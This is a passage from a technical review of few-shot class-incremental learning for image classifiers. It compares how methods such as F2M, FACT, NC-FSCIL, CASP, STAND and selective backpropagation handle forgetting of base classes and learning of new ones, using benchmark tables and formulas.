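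Unprotected fine-tuning was only 0.8 points behind the frozen network after the first few-shot session, but 5.5 points behind after the second, 11.5 after the third and 28.1 after the fourth. This acceleration fits the curvature formula, in which damage grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, if successive sessions move the weights in similar directions. Shi and colleagues trained for only six epochs per session, which probably explains why the collapse came later than in other fine-tuning experiments.

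F2M clearly reduces the damage from fine-tuning, but a frozen backbone avoids that damage too. Clamping alone ended 1.3 points below the frozen network, and full F2M ended 0.8 points above it. F2M started slightly lower, so a better start does not explain its lead. The lead could come from adapting to the new classes or from base training that produced better features. The ablation does not include a frozen backbone trained with noise, which would separate these explanations.

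Raising $b$, which gives the weights more room to move, did little for new classes. Final accuracy on them rose from 21.03% to 22.52% as $b$ increased from 0.0025 to 0.02, then fell to 21.77% at 0.08. Searching for a wider flat region also lowered accuracy after the base session, from 64.85% at the smallest $b$ to 62.25% at the largest. Shi and colleagues warn that the flat region may be too small for classes with many training images. F2M therefore relies partly on few-shot sessions needing only small updates.

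### Reserving room for future classes

Ordinary base training separates the base classes from one another without accounting for later classes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Forward Compatible Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* that the base classes then spread over the whole feature space and leave no room for new ones. Their method, FACT, adds empty "virtual" classes to the head during base training, by default as many as there will be new classes.

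FACT first trains the model to assign each image to its correct class, as usual. It then removes that class from the options and trains the model, with a much smaller weight, to assign the image to the nearest virtual class. The model's second choice for a photograph of a cat therefore becomes a virtual class instead of, say, the dog class. This pushes other base classes away from the region reserved for the virtual class and makes each base class more compact.

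FACT also creates artificial examples by mixing the intermediate features of two images from different classes. It trains each mixture towards the nearest virtual class and, more weakly, towards the nearest base class, so that the virtual classes do not take too much space from the base classes. After base training, the backbone stays frozen and new classes get ordinary prototypes. Predictions still depend partly on how the image and each real class relate to the virtual classes.

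Readers can check for a better start fairly directly from the published results. The figures for plain prototypes, compared by angle, and for CEC, which adjusts prototypes with a graph, come from earlier papers.

| Benchmark | Plain prototypes, start to end | CEC, start to end | FACT, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.55% to 47.68% | 73.07% to 49.14% | 74.60% to 52.10% |
| miniImageNet | 70.37% to 45.63% | 72.00% to 47.63% | 72.56% to 50.49% |
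| CUB-200 | 75.52% to 49.31% | 75.85% to 52.28% | 75.90% to 56.94% |

On CUB-200, FACT and CEC started with almost the same accuracy, but FACT ended 4.7 points higher, so its lead arose during the few-shot sessions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also plot accuracy for base and new classes separately on that dataset and conclude that FACT recognises new classes better. If FACT's base-class accuracy did not rise after the base session, it must have recognised at least 38% of the new-class images at the end.

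Reserving a region for new classes, as FACT does, prepares the model for those classes more than it protects old weights, since the frozen prototypes cannot be overwritten in any case. In the TEEN experiments, FACT still labelled two-thirds of new-class images on miniImageNet as base classes after the last session. Reserving a region does not guarantee that the backbone will place images of real new classes there. A prototype computed from five images is also inaccurate. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues increased the number of images per new class from one to 50 on miniImageNet, FACT's final accuracy rose, with little gain beyond 20.

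Chen, Yang and Xu, in *Pseudo Informative Episode Construction for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, a 2025 paper, try to make the preparation more realistic. They object that earlier rehearsal methods such as CEC build their pretend new classes from base images, which the backbone already knows well. Their method describes the features of each base class by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then mixes two classes $m$ and $n$:

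$$\hat\mu=\lambda\mu_m+(1-\lambda)\mu_n,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\lambda\Sigma_m+(1-\lambda)\Sigma_n$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It keeps the mixtures that differ most from one another and from the base classes. It draws a few features from each as training examples and others as test examples, and uses them to train a module that adjusts prototypes and image features together.

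The centre of each mixed pretend class lies on the line between two base classes, so the method cannot produce a class outside the region the base classes span. The pretend classes are also about as compact as base classes. If the features of real new classes are more scattered, as the ADBS paper suggests, practising on the pretend classes is easier than learning the real ones in later sessions.

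### Fixed, evenly spaced directions

In *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature-Classifier Alignment for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) attribute forgetting to a mismatch between the features and the classifier, which can arise when either one changes in later sessions. Their method, NC-FSCIL, fixes the classifier's weights for all classes, including those that arrive later, before base training begins.

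The arrangement comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a network keeps training on balanced data after it already classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class points spread out evenly around their common centre. The head's weight vector for each class aligns with the direction from that centre to the class's point.

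Suppose that $C$ directions, each represented by a vector $e_i$ of length one, all have the same cosine $a$ with one another. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{C}e_i\Big\rVert^2=C+C(C-1)\,a\ \ge 0,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad a\ge-\frac1{C-1}$$

The directions are as far apart as possible when $a=-1/(C-1)$. Two directions then point opposite ways, three are 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, about 109.5 degrees apart. The arrangement needs at least $C-1$ dimensions.

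With many classes, the angle between class directions is close to 90 degrees. It is 90.97 degrees for the 60 base classes of CIFAR-100 and 90.58 degrees for all 100 classes, so reserving 40 extra directions reduces the separation between base classes by only 0.4 degrees. A feature space with several hundred dimensions easily fits all 100 directions. The difficulty is getting the features of new-class images to point in the directions reserved for them.

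NC-FSCIL does this with a small projection layer between the backbone and the fixed head. It scales the projected features $\hat\mu$ to length one and trains them with the loss

$$\tfrac12\big(w_y^\top\hat\mu-1\big)^2$$

which pulls an image towards the direction $w_y$ of its own class. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss does not also push the image away from other classes. In the few-shot sessions, the backbone is frozen and only the projection layer trains, on the new images and one stored average feature for each old class.

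Yang and colleagues compared this design to a learned head and to a fixed head trained with cross-entropy. They report final accuracy and performance drop, which add up to the starting accuracy.

| Head and loss | CIFAR-100, start to end | miniImageNet, start to end | CUB-200, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, cross-entropy | 82.27% to 52.13% | 84.57% to 50.04% | 79.57% to 50.38% |
| Fixed, cross-entropy | 81.78% to 54.42% | 84.87% to 56.66% | 80.10% to 56.83% |
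| Fixed, new loss | 82.52% to 56.11% | 84.02% to 58.31% | 80.45% to 59.44% |

The starting accuracies for each dataset differ by less than a point, so almost all of the improvement occurs during the few-shot sessions. The comparison does not show that even spacing caused the improvement, because fixing the head also prevents later training from lowering old classes' weights or lengthening new ones. A head fixed in another arrangement would have the same protection, so testing one would show how much the spacing adds.

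Comparing different methods makes it harder to isolate the effect of starting accuracy. On CIFAR-100, NC-FSCIL started 3.5 points above ALICE and ended 2.0 points above it. On miniImageNet, its lead shrank from 3.4 points to 2.6.

Yang and colleagues prove that the best features for every session line up with the fixed directions, even when some classes have far fewer images than others. Their proof leaves out the backbone and treats each training image's features as free variables, so it shows where the training features should go, but not whether five examples are enough to train the projection layer to map other images of the class there. In the re-run by Tang and colleagues, NC-FSCIL recognised new classes better than SAVC but lost more accuracy on the base classes.

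### When better base features hurt new classes

Good base accuracy does not guarantee useful features for later classes. Zou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Margin-Based Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning with Class-Level Overfitting Mitigation*, published in 2022, study this conflict by adding a margin $m$ to the base loss. The classifier scores each class by its cosine with the image's features, and the loss for an image of class $y$ is

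$$-\log\frac{e^{\tau(\cos_y-m)}}{e^{\tau(\cos_y-m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\tau\cos_j}}$$

where $\tau$ is usually 16. Suppose that an image has a cosine of 0.7 with its own class and 0.5 with the nearest other class. A margin of 0.3 makes the loss treat the first score as 0.4, so training continues to push the classes apart even though the image is already on the right side of the boundary. A margin of −0.3 makes it count as 1.0, and the loss almost stops pushing.

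On CIFAR-100, increasing the margin raised accuracy on the base classes and lowered accuracy on the new ones. A negative margin had the opposite effect. Neither improved overall accuracy when applied directly to the backbone's features.

Zou and colleagues examined individual features to find the cause. With a larger margin, each image strongly activated fewer features, and the features most important for one class responded less to other classes. Features that respond only to lions separate lions well from other base classes, but they are less useful for a tiger class added later than features that respond to cats in general.

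They also measured how similar the backbone's output was to that of its first layer, which mostly detects edges and corners. The measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two outputs match exactly up to rotation and overall scale. It was 0.243 with a margin of −0.5, 0.131 with no margin and 0.058 with a margin of 0.4. They conclude that a negative margin lets the network rely on simple patterns that many classes share, while a positive one favours complex patterns specific to a class. The measurements fit this explanation but do not prove that the change in patterns caused the change in accuracy.

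Their method, CLOM, applies a negative margin to the backbone's features and a positive margin to an extra layer on top of them. It then joins the two sets of features for classification, so each set must partly serve the other's purpose. CLOM also adjusts the margin for each pair of classes according to their similarity.

On CIFAR-100, the full method raised final session accuracy from 47.02% to 50.25%. In the ablation, base accuracy rose from 72.32% to 74.20% and new-class accuracy from 37.40% to 41.17%, but these figures don't measure how much the network forgot. The full method's base accuracy in the ablation equals its accuracy after the base session on all three benchmarks. Its new-class accuracy on miniImageNet is 33.60%, while Tang and colleagues measured 11.6% with all classes as options, so the ablation probably included only the new classes as options.

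On that reading, the figures show slightly higher base accuracy and features that better distinguish new classes from one another. The higher base accuracy can explain about 1.1 of the 3.2 points gained on CIFAR-100. On CUB-200, base accuracy rose by only 0.09 points and final session accuracy by 1.80, so nearly all of the gain came in later sessions.

NC-FSCIL and CLOM both apply the strongest separation between classes in an extra layer above the backbone. The backbone's own features may therefore still represent similarities between classes, so the margin experiments may not be evidence against NC-FSCIL, even though it also forces classes apart.

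### Stacking the changes

*A Bag of Tricks for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Roy, Park and colleagues, 2024) combines six existing techniques, adding them one at a time to a frozen network with prototypes. The first is supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The second assigns evenly spaced directions to the classes after the network has trained for a while, so that each class gets the direction nearest to its features. The third uses heavily altered images as additional classes during base training.

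The fourth technique, subnetwork tuning, updates only part of the network in the few-shot sessions. After base training, it finds a subset of weights that performs about as well on the base classes as the whole network. It freezes those weights and the early layers, then fine-tunes the rest at a low learning rate. The last two techniques are training without labels before the base session, and adding the task of predicting how far an image has been rotated.

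The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100. The separate figures for base and new classes are calculated from the gains and differences that Roy and colleagues report.

| Techniques so far | All classes | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network with prototypes | 43.77% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| Contrastive loss | 50.16% | 71.2% | 18.6% |
| Evenly spaced directions | 51.10% | 71.4% | 20.7% |
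| Additional classes | 51.65% | 71.5% | 21.9% |
| Subnetwork tuning | 58.12% | 74.9% | 33.0% |
| Training without labels and rotation task | 58.55% | 76.6% | 31.4% |

The original network started at 70.05% accuracy and lost about 4.3 points on the base classes. The full combination started at 80.25% and lost about 3.6. Its final accuracy was 14.8 points higher than the original network's. Of that gain, 8.3 points therefore come from better recognition of new classes, 6.1 from the higher starting accuracy, and only 0.4 from losing less base accuracy.

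Starting accuracy matters even more on miniImageNet, where the full combination began 15.2 points above the original network and ended 14.0 points above it. On ImageNet-1K, with 500 base classes and ten images per new class, the combination led SAVC by 1.6 points after the base session and 2.1 after the last.

Separation between classes does not fully explain the gains. Contrastive loss increased the distance between class prototypes and made each class more compact. Adding the extra classes then reduced the distance between prototypes, but accuracy on new classes still rose by 1.2 points. Learning to distinguish more kinds of image during base training may give the backbone more varied features, whether or not the base classes move further apart.

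Removing groups of techniques gives the clearest evidence here that base training can determine whether a later update helps or harms accuracy. Subnetwork tuning on its own lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 43.77% to 37.34%, but after the three changes that separate the base classes, the same tuning raised it from 51.65% to 58.12%. The size of the benefit also depends on which other techniques are used, since tuning added only 2.7 points when the network already had the last two techniques.

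Subnetwork tuning also appears to have raised base accuracy by 3.4 points, which is surprising for a step that trains on new classes. This may be because it moves new-class features away from base prototypes, so fewer base images end up closest to a new prototype. The choice of layers also mattered in a separate comparison, where tuning only the last block ended at 52.51% and tuning the whole backbone ended at 49.11%.

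The paper's comparison with earlier methods is less reliable than its ablations because several rows of its CIFAR-100 table, including the one for F2M, contain results published for miniImageNet.

### Adapting part of the network again

A frozen backbone limits what a network can learn about new classes, so some recent methods allow limited changes after the base session. *Divide and Conquer* keeps the backbone frozen and places two projection layers above it. One, $g_{\text{old}}$, stays as it was after base training, while the other, $g_{\text{new}}$, trains in the few-shot sessions. The network mixes their outputs:

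$$(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{old}}(f)+\alpha\,g_{\text{new}}(f)$$

where $f$ is the backbone's feature vector. At $\alpha=0$, the projected features cannot change at all. At $\alpha=0.1$, a change in the output of $g_{\text{new}}$ moves the mixture by a tenth as much. The head still trains, so even $\alpha=0$ would not rule out forgetting there.

To protect the head and the trainable projection, the method replays one average feature for each old class, as NC-FSCIL does. These averages remain valid only because the backbone does not change. They also contain little information about the spread of a class, so training can keep a class's average feature on the right side of a boundary while the features of images further from the average cross it.

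NC-FSCIL and *Divide and Conquer* weight the old averages differently. NC-FSCIL counts every new image and every old average equally, so a new class with five images has five times the weight of an old class. *Divide and Conquer* averages the loss over the new images and over the old classes separately, then adds the two. In the first few-shot session on CIFAR-100, each of the five new classes has a weight of 1/5 and each of the 60 old ones 1/60, a ratio of 12. By the last session, with 95 old classes, the ratio is 19. This loss therefore favours new classes more with each session, and the fixed projection has to counteract more of that bias.

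The 2025 weight-space ensemble method blends old and new weights. Like clamping, this keeps the network closer to its base weights than unrestricted fine-tuning would. Blending shrinks all weight changes in the same proportion, whereas clamping limits larger changes to $b$ and leaves smaller ones untouched. If a few large changes cause most of the forgetting, clamping should preserve more of what the network learned about new classes. If many small changes cause it, blending would reduce the forgetting but clamping would not.

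## Tests with networks pre-trained on large outside datasets

A network trained only on the base session must learn its features from 60 or 100 classes. Most recent work instead starts from a network pre-trained on millions of outside images, whose features separate many of the new classes before the first few-shot session. The network then has less to learn in that session, so researchers can train only a few weights or none. Accuracy usually falls much less in these tests, largely because the network recognises new classes nearly as well as base ones. It is harder to say whether training the whole network on five images per class would still cause forgetting, because most methods avoid this.

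### Recognising classes from features or names

The usual backbone is a vision transformer (ViT), which processes the image patches along with one extra vector, the class token. The class token gathers information from the patches at each layer, and its final value is used as the image's features.

CLIP pairs an image network with a text network, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar features. As *Unlocking Patch-Level Features for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) explains, CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with the text features of "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on. Continual CLIP, one of the methods compared in *Dual-Mode Low-Rank Learner with Bridge-Prototype Ensemble for Vision-Language Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), keeps CLIP frozen and only adds the names of new classes to the list of options. It needs no training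 images of those classes, so having few of them cannot lower its accuracy. Accuracy on old classes can fall only because the list grows.

In *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had ample training data for each class and got better accuracy by starting the classifier from average image features than from text features of the class names. The better choice is less clear with five images per class, because an average of five has sampling error that a text feature lacks.

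### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning trains a few added vectors and leaves the pre-trained weights alone. It works through attention, the operation by which the class token gathers information. Each token $x_j$ produces a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The class token's query is compared with every key, and the result is a weighted average of the values:

$$\sum_j a_jv_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{q_{\text{cls}}^\top k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_i e^{q_{\text{cls}}^\top k_i/\sqrt d}}$$

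where $d$ is the length of a key. One variant, prefix tuning, adds extra keys and values that training can adjust. *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters* (2026) uses it for ample-data CIL, with a single prompt shared by all sessions.

*CASP* adds no tokens. It shifts the class token's own query, key and value in every layer:

$$\tilde q=q+p_q,\qquad \tilde k=k+p_k,\qquad \tilde v=v+p_v$$

Suppose the class token gives equal attention to a patch showing a bird's head and a patch of sky. If $p_q$ raises the exponent for the head by one, the head gets 73% of the attention and the sky gets 27%. The features now describe the head more than the sky, although no pre-trained weight has changed.

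The method learns these vectors in the base session, over 30 passes through the data. It randomly drops parts of them to avoid overfitting the base classes, and mixes the intermediate features of pairs of images to imitate future classes. Another added vector counteracts what the class token retained from pre-training. Training stops after the base session, and each new class gets a prototype from its five images. With 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, the three shifts per layer total 27,648 trainable parameters, in a network of about 86 million.

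The next table gives session accuracy from the base session to the last, averaged over five runs. All four methods start from the same ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The test uses 100 of them as base classes and adds the rest in ten 10-way 5-shot sessions. L2P chooses prompts from a pool, and ASP combines shared prompts with prompts computed from each image.

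| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 84.7% to 72.3% | 82.4% to 73.6% | 73.9% to 56.8% |
| TEEN | 92.9% to 84.0% | 88.8% to 80.0% | 84.6% to 54.9% |
| ASP | 92.2% to 86.7% | 87.1% to 83.5% | 83.3% to 69.7% |
| CASP | 93.4% to 88.1% | 89.4% to 85.8% | 83.7% to 73.8% |

On CUB-200, CASP ended with 85.3% accuracy on the new classes. Base and new classes each supply about half of the test images, so base accuracy must have ended near 86.3%, about three points below its start. Accuracy on new classes therefore ended only about one point below accuracy on base classes, compared with 22 to 59 points below for the networks trained from scratch on miniImageNet that Tang and colleagues re-ran.

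The results for TEEN, which moves new prototypes towards similar base prototypes, show how much of the improvement comes from the backbone. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell by 22.3 points with a network trained from scratch and by 8.9 with the pre-trained ViT. But on ImageNet-R it fell by 29.7 points, even though it started slightly above CASP's. Good features for the base classes therefore do not guarantee a small drop in accuracy, even in a pre-trained network. Adapting the class token to the style of the images seems to help a great deal on ImageNet-R.

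### Tuning prototypes

*Unlocking Prototype Potential* leaves the features alone and trains the prototypes. Its argument is that a modern pre-trained backbone already has the necessary features, so the remaining problem is where to put the boundaries between classes. The backbones are DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from very large image collections without labels. For each class $c$, the method adds two learned offsets to the ordinary prototype:

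$$p_c=p_c^{\text{raw}}+p_c^{\text{class}}+o_c^{\text{task}}$$

The class offset starts close to zero, so training begins from the ordinary prototype. All classes in a session share one vector, and a small network for each class converts it into that class's task offset. Training lasts 100 passes in the base session and 60 in each few-shot session. It minimises cross-entropy plus a small penalty that keeps images away from the prototypes of other classes. At the end of each session, the method freezes that session's prototypes so later sessions cannot overwrite them.

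To classify an image, the method approximates its features by a weighted sum of all the prototypes. It then checks how well each class's own share of that sum matches the features, relative to the size of its weight, and picks the class with the smallest mismatch. On CUB-200, accuracy went from 89.49% to 85.10% with DINOv2 and from 90.32% to 86.48% with DINOv3. Removing the offsets from the DINOv2 version gave these results:

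| Offsets | After the base session | After the last session | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.78% | 83.31% | 2.47 |
| Class only | 89.07% | 84.46% | 4.61 |
| Task only | 88.82% | 83.37% | 5.45 |
| Both | 89.49% | 85.10% | 4.39 |

The version without offsets has the smallest drop and the lowest final accuracy. Using both offsets raised accuracy by 3.71 points in the base session but by only 1.79 at the end. If the base classes kept their gain, that would add about 1.86 points to the final accuracy, because they make up half of the final test. On that assumption, tuning gave the new classes no net benefit, and the task offset by itself would have lowered their accuracy by about three points.

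Another comparison in the paper is more favourable to few-shot tuning: continuing to tune after the base session gave higher average accuracy than stopping there and giving new classes ordinary prototypes. Both results can hold if the tuned base prototypes cause images of new classes to be misclassified as base classes, and the new offsets correct these errors. Separate accuracies for base and new classes would show whether this explanation is right, but the paper does not report them.

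Final accuracy also depended on the choice of pre-training. It was highest with DINOv2 and DINOv3, lower with a network trained on labelled ImageNet images, and lowest with iBOT, which, like the DINO networks, was trained without labels.

### Distilling a large network into a small one

Kim and Baek (2026), in *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own*, use a large pre-trained network, DINOv3-L, only as a teacher. Their method, STAND, trains a small ResNet-12 from scratch on fine-grained classes, which differ only in details, such as aircraft models or makes of car.

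Ordinary distillation transferred much of the teacher's accuracy on base classes but only about half of its accuracy on new ones. STAND therefore changes what the small student network copies. Kim and Baek first train a classifier for the base classes on top of the frozen teacher, and give the student a fixed copy of that classifier's class directions. They then give both networks composite images, made by shrinking one training picture and pasting it onto another. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's similarity scores between each composite and a set of reference images, and how those scores change when a different picture is pasted onto the same background.

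The aircraft dataset has 60 base classes with 50 training images each, followed by eight 5-way 5-shot sessions. On this dataset, these changes raised final base accuracy from 69.13% to 83.17%. New-class accuracy rose from 15.80% to 42.25%, although the student's features were fixed before it received any images of those classes.

The last step corrects the prototypes for having so few images. Scale every feature vector to length one, and let $\rho$ be the average similarity between two images of the same class. A prototype from $n$ images, also scaled to length one, keeps on average about this share of the similarity to test images that a perfect prototype would have:

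$$\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}}$$

Kim and Baek measured $\rho=0.40$ for the new aircraft classes, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.88 for five images and 0.99 for 50. An image of a new class therefore scores about 12% too low on its own class, while the score of a base-class image is almost unaffected. Real features followed the formula closely. The average similarity between a test image and its own prototype was 0.40 when the prototype came from one image, 0.55 with five and 0.61 with 20.

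STAND compensates by multiplying each class's score by $\kappa^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The effect on the final session was large:

| Strength $\gamma$ | Base classes | New classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.17% | 42.25% | 66.80% |
| 0.5 | 78.03% | 56.85% | 69.56% |
| 1 | 67.73% | 68.45% | 68.02% |

The network's weights are identical in all three rows, yet changing the length of the prototypes moved base accuracy by 15 points, as much as the largest loss among the miniImageNet methods that Tang and colleagues re-ran. A reader who saw only the base column could easily mistake this change for forgetting.

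STAND's results are averages over three runs at $\gamma=0.5$. The methods compared with it are MEL, which updates its feature extractor in later sessions; LGF, which distils CLIP into a small network; and DPCL, which prepares for later sessions with virtual classes. All four use a ResNet-12 trained from scratch on the aircraft images.

| Method | Base classes, before | Base classes, after | New classes |
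|---|---|---|---|
| LGF | 66.30% | 62.90% | 21.35% |
| MEL | 70.93% | 65.03% | 27.60% |
| DPCL | 71.50% | 49.93% | 40.40% |
| STAND | 85.41% | 77.92% | 56.20% |

MEL lost less base accuracy than STAND (5.9 points against 7.5), even though MEL keeps updating its features and STAND freezes them. STAND still ended with much higher accuracy on both base and new classes. On CUB-200, STAND lost 5.6 points of base accuracy and ended at 53.29% on the new classes; on Stanford Cars, it lost 4.0 points and ended at 69.55%.

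A bigger teacher did not always help. DINOv3-7B, 22 times the size of DINOv3-L, was more accurate itself but produced a weaker student.

### Does training on few images still cause forgetting?

CASP and STAND sidestep this question, because neither trains the network after the base session. Ma'sum and colleagues call the training of small added parts a breakthrough against forgetting, and point out that such methods train between 0.2 and 11.9 million weights, compared with 11.7 to 41.7 million for the older ones. But a low count does not by itself keep old classes safe. A prompt shared by all classes affects the features of every image, so changing it can pull old images away from their stored prototypes. ASP is exposed to this risk. According to *Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, it builds part of its prompt as

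$$\alpha\,p_{\text{avg}}+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ depends on the image and $p_{\text{avg}}$ is a shared memory that ASP updates from session to session.

The limited direct evidence on prompts suggests that training them on few-shot sessions brings little benefit. In the experiments for *CASP*, continuing to tune the prompts in those sessions raised accuracy slightly on CUB-200 and lowered it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. *Unlocking Prototype Potential* compares two prompt methods, ASP and SEC, with versions that stopped training after the base session. The extra training barely changed their average accuracy on CUB-200. Neither paper reports how much of any change was on the base classes, so the extra training may be causing forgetting of old classes, failing to teach new ones, or doing a little of both.

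In the same comparison, TEEN did worse with its full procedure than with ordinary prototypes. The paper attributes this to overfitting, but TEEN does no training in the few-shot sessions. A more likely cause is that the pre-trained features already gave good prototypes, and moving those prototypes towards the base classes made them worse.

The ablation of *CASP* on CUB-200 appears at first to show that a pre-trained network can collapse. A ViT with all its weights fine-tuned started at 85.2% accuracy and ended at 28.2%, with 16.4% on new classes. Base accuracy must therefore have ended near 40%, a loss of about 45 points. Accuracy averaged about 25% over the nine sessions in between, so most of the drop came early.

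That pattern would fit a network that kept training on the few-shot images, but the paper states that training stopped after the base session in all its experiments. If so, adding new prototypes must by itself have caused nearly half of the base images to be misclassified as new classes. This is hard to believe, because a similar network with frozen weights lost three points. Either the baseline did keep training or something else went wrong with it, such as a mismatch between the fine-tuned features and the prototypes. The figures don't show which happened, or whether the scarcity of images mattered, since no run used more images per class.

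A CUB-200 experiment by Wang, Ji and colleagues with a frozen pre-trained transformer suggested that the classifier head remains prone to forgetting whatever the backbone. Pre-training improves the features that reach the head, but gradient steps on new images can still lower the scores of old classes.

### Were the new classes really new?

Pre-training on ImageNet covers every class in miniImageNet, including the 40 that the benchmark introduces as new, and may include the test images themselves. The network's high accuracy on a new class after five images could therefore come from the hundreds of images of that class used in pre-training. This overlap also weakens the test of forgetting, because images of a class the network already recognises produce small gradients and so change its weights little.

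*Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization* notes in a caption that ImageNet pre-training leaks information into miniImageNet. Its method, GCMR, starts with a ViT pre-trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet images. GCMR fine-tunes this network on the base classes and then freezes it. The same ViT reached 87.35% accuracy on the base classes of miniImageNet with pre-training, but only 37.40% without it.

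The next table includes two methods that also use language. CPE-CLIP builds on CLIP, and PriViLege tunes a pre-trained ViT with prompts and knowledge from a language model.

| Method | miniImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCMR | 87.38% to 59.85% | 85.52% to 58.84% | 80.64% to 59.87% |
| CPE-CLIP | 90.23% to 82.77% | 87.83% to 80.52% | 81.58% to 64.60% |
| PriViLege | 96.68% to 94.10% | 90.88% to 86.06% | 82.21% to 75.08% |

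PriViLege's accuracy drops least on miniImageNet, which overlaps completely with the pre-training data. If its accuracy on the base classes did not rise, it recognised at least 90% of the new-class images, choosing among 100 classes after seeing five examples of each new class. The obvious explanation for such high accuracy is leakage from the pre-training data.

GCMR's results complicate that explanation. Its network had also seen the new classes, yet it lost 27.5 points on miniImageNet and finished only 1.3 points above a version with a ResNet-12 trained from scratch. Seeing images without labels may not teach a network to group them by class, and fine-tuning every weight on the base classes may have erased some of what it had learned. Results on ImageNet-R also complicate the explanation. A ViT trained on labelled ImageNet photographs has been trained on all of ImageNet-R's classes, but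 accuracy fell most on that dataset in the comparison of prompt methods.

One reply to the objection is to test on other datasets, commonly the bird dataset CUB-200. Ma'sum and colleagues consider it a fair basis for comparison because older methods also start from pre-trained networks there. That does not make the classes new to the networks, however, since ImageNet includes dozens of bird species.

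Pre-trained networks are less accurate on aircraft. In the results that Kim and Baek collected, PriViLege ended with 41.77% accuracy on base classes and 33.75% on new ones. BiMC, which combines image and text prototypes from a frozen CLIP, ended with 47.33% and 36.05%. Both do poorly on base and new classes alike, so their main difficulty is telling aircraft models apart rather than remembering the first 60. On cars, BiMC reached 78.72% and 71.13%. How well a pre-trained network learns from few images therefore depends heavily on what its earlier training covered.

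The objection also applies to STAND. Its student is not trained on outside photographs, but it learns from similarities computed by a teacher whose training collection may well contain the new aircraft. *Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* brings in outside data through a pre-trained image generator. It fits a short description of each new class to the generator, uses that description to produce extra pictures, and keeps those that match the class name and differ from one another. The generator was trained on far more photographs than the five labelled ones the method receives per class.

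The practical reply is stronger, because people who build a classifier today can start from a pre-trained network and have no reason to discard its pre-training for the sake of a clean experiment. The small drops in these tests are a fair guide to how much accuracy they will lose, as long as their new classes resemble something in the pre-training data. Common animals and household objects meet that condition, but it is less certain for the phone owner in Tao and colleagues' example, who might want to tell one family member's mug from another's.

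## Tests with many more sessions and with new classes from a different source

The usual benchmarks have eight or ten few-shot sessions, and the new classes come from the same dataset as the base classes. A classifier in regular use may go through more sessions and get its new classes from a different source. For example, a phone owner who adds a few categories every month would pass ten sessions within a year, and their photographs may look quite different from the images the manufacturer used to train the classifier on the base classes.

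*Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, by Khan, Al-Atrash and Ayub, includes one test with 80 few-shot sessions and two others that take the new classes from another dataset. The tests compare a new method, selective backpropagation, with several existing ones.

### How selective backpropagation divides the network

The method sorts the weights of every layer into three sets. Assigned weights learn the current session's classes, frozen weights hold what earlier sessions learned, and free weights wait for later sessions. At the start of a session, the method assigns some of the free weights at random. When the session ends, it freezes them permanently. Gradient descent changes only the assigned weights:

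$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(\nabla L\odot M)$$

Here $M$ is one for assigned weights and zero for all others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. On CIFAR-100, the base session gets 85% of each layer's weights and each few-shot session gets about 1.9%. Random assignment saves the time that similar methods spend searching for important weights. All nine sessions took 14 minutes in total, compared with 20 to 486 minutes for ten other methods.

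Free weights still take part in the network's calculations, so training them later could change the scores of base classes. Suppose they add 0.3 to the score of one base class. If they keep the same random values throughout base training, the assigned weights can come to depend on that 0.3. When a later session trains the free weights and their contribution becomes −0.2, the score falls by 0.5, although the base session's own weights have not changed. The method therefore gives all free weights new random values at the start of every epoch. Their contribution keeps changing, so training has to find assigned weights that work without it.

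New classes get prototypes from their five images, and the classifier picks the nearest prototype. It measures distance only on the features allocated up to the current session $t$:

$$d\big(m_t\odot\varphi(x),\;m_t\odot\mu_c\big)$$

where $m_t$ is one for allocated features and zero for the rest. This keeps the random output of free weights out of the comparison. However, a prototype keeps the values it had when its class arrived. In features allocated later, those values came from untrained weights, and they enter the distance as soon as a later session allocates the features. Old classes can therefore lose accuracy even if their own weights never change.

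Khan and colleagues removed parts of the method on CIFAR-100:

| Version | After the base session | After the first few-shot session | After the last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.70% | 78.40% | 57.90% |
| All weights trained in every session | 84.10% | 13.90% | 4.30% |
| Free weights not re-randomised | 82.57% | 1.88% | 1.56% |

When every weight could change, base accuracy after one few-shot session was at most 15.1%, a limit that assumes the network got every new-class image wrong. Training on 25 images had lowered base accuracy by at least 69 points. The same paper's plain fine-tuning run also updated the whole network, but still had 51.40% session accuracy at that stage. A likely reason is that the version in the table kept its old prototypes fixed while the backbone's features moved away from them.

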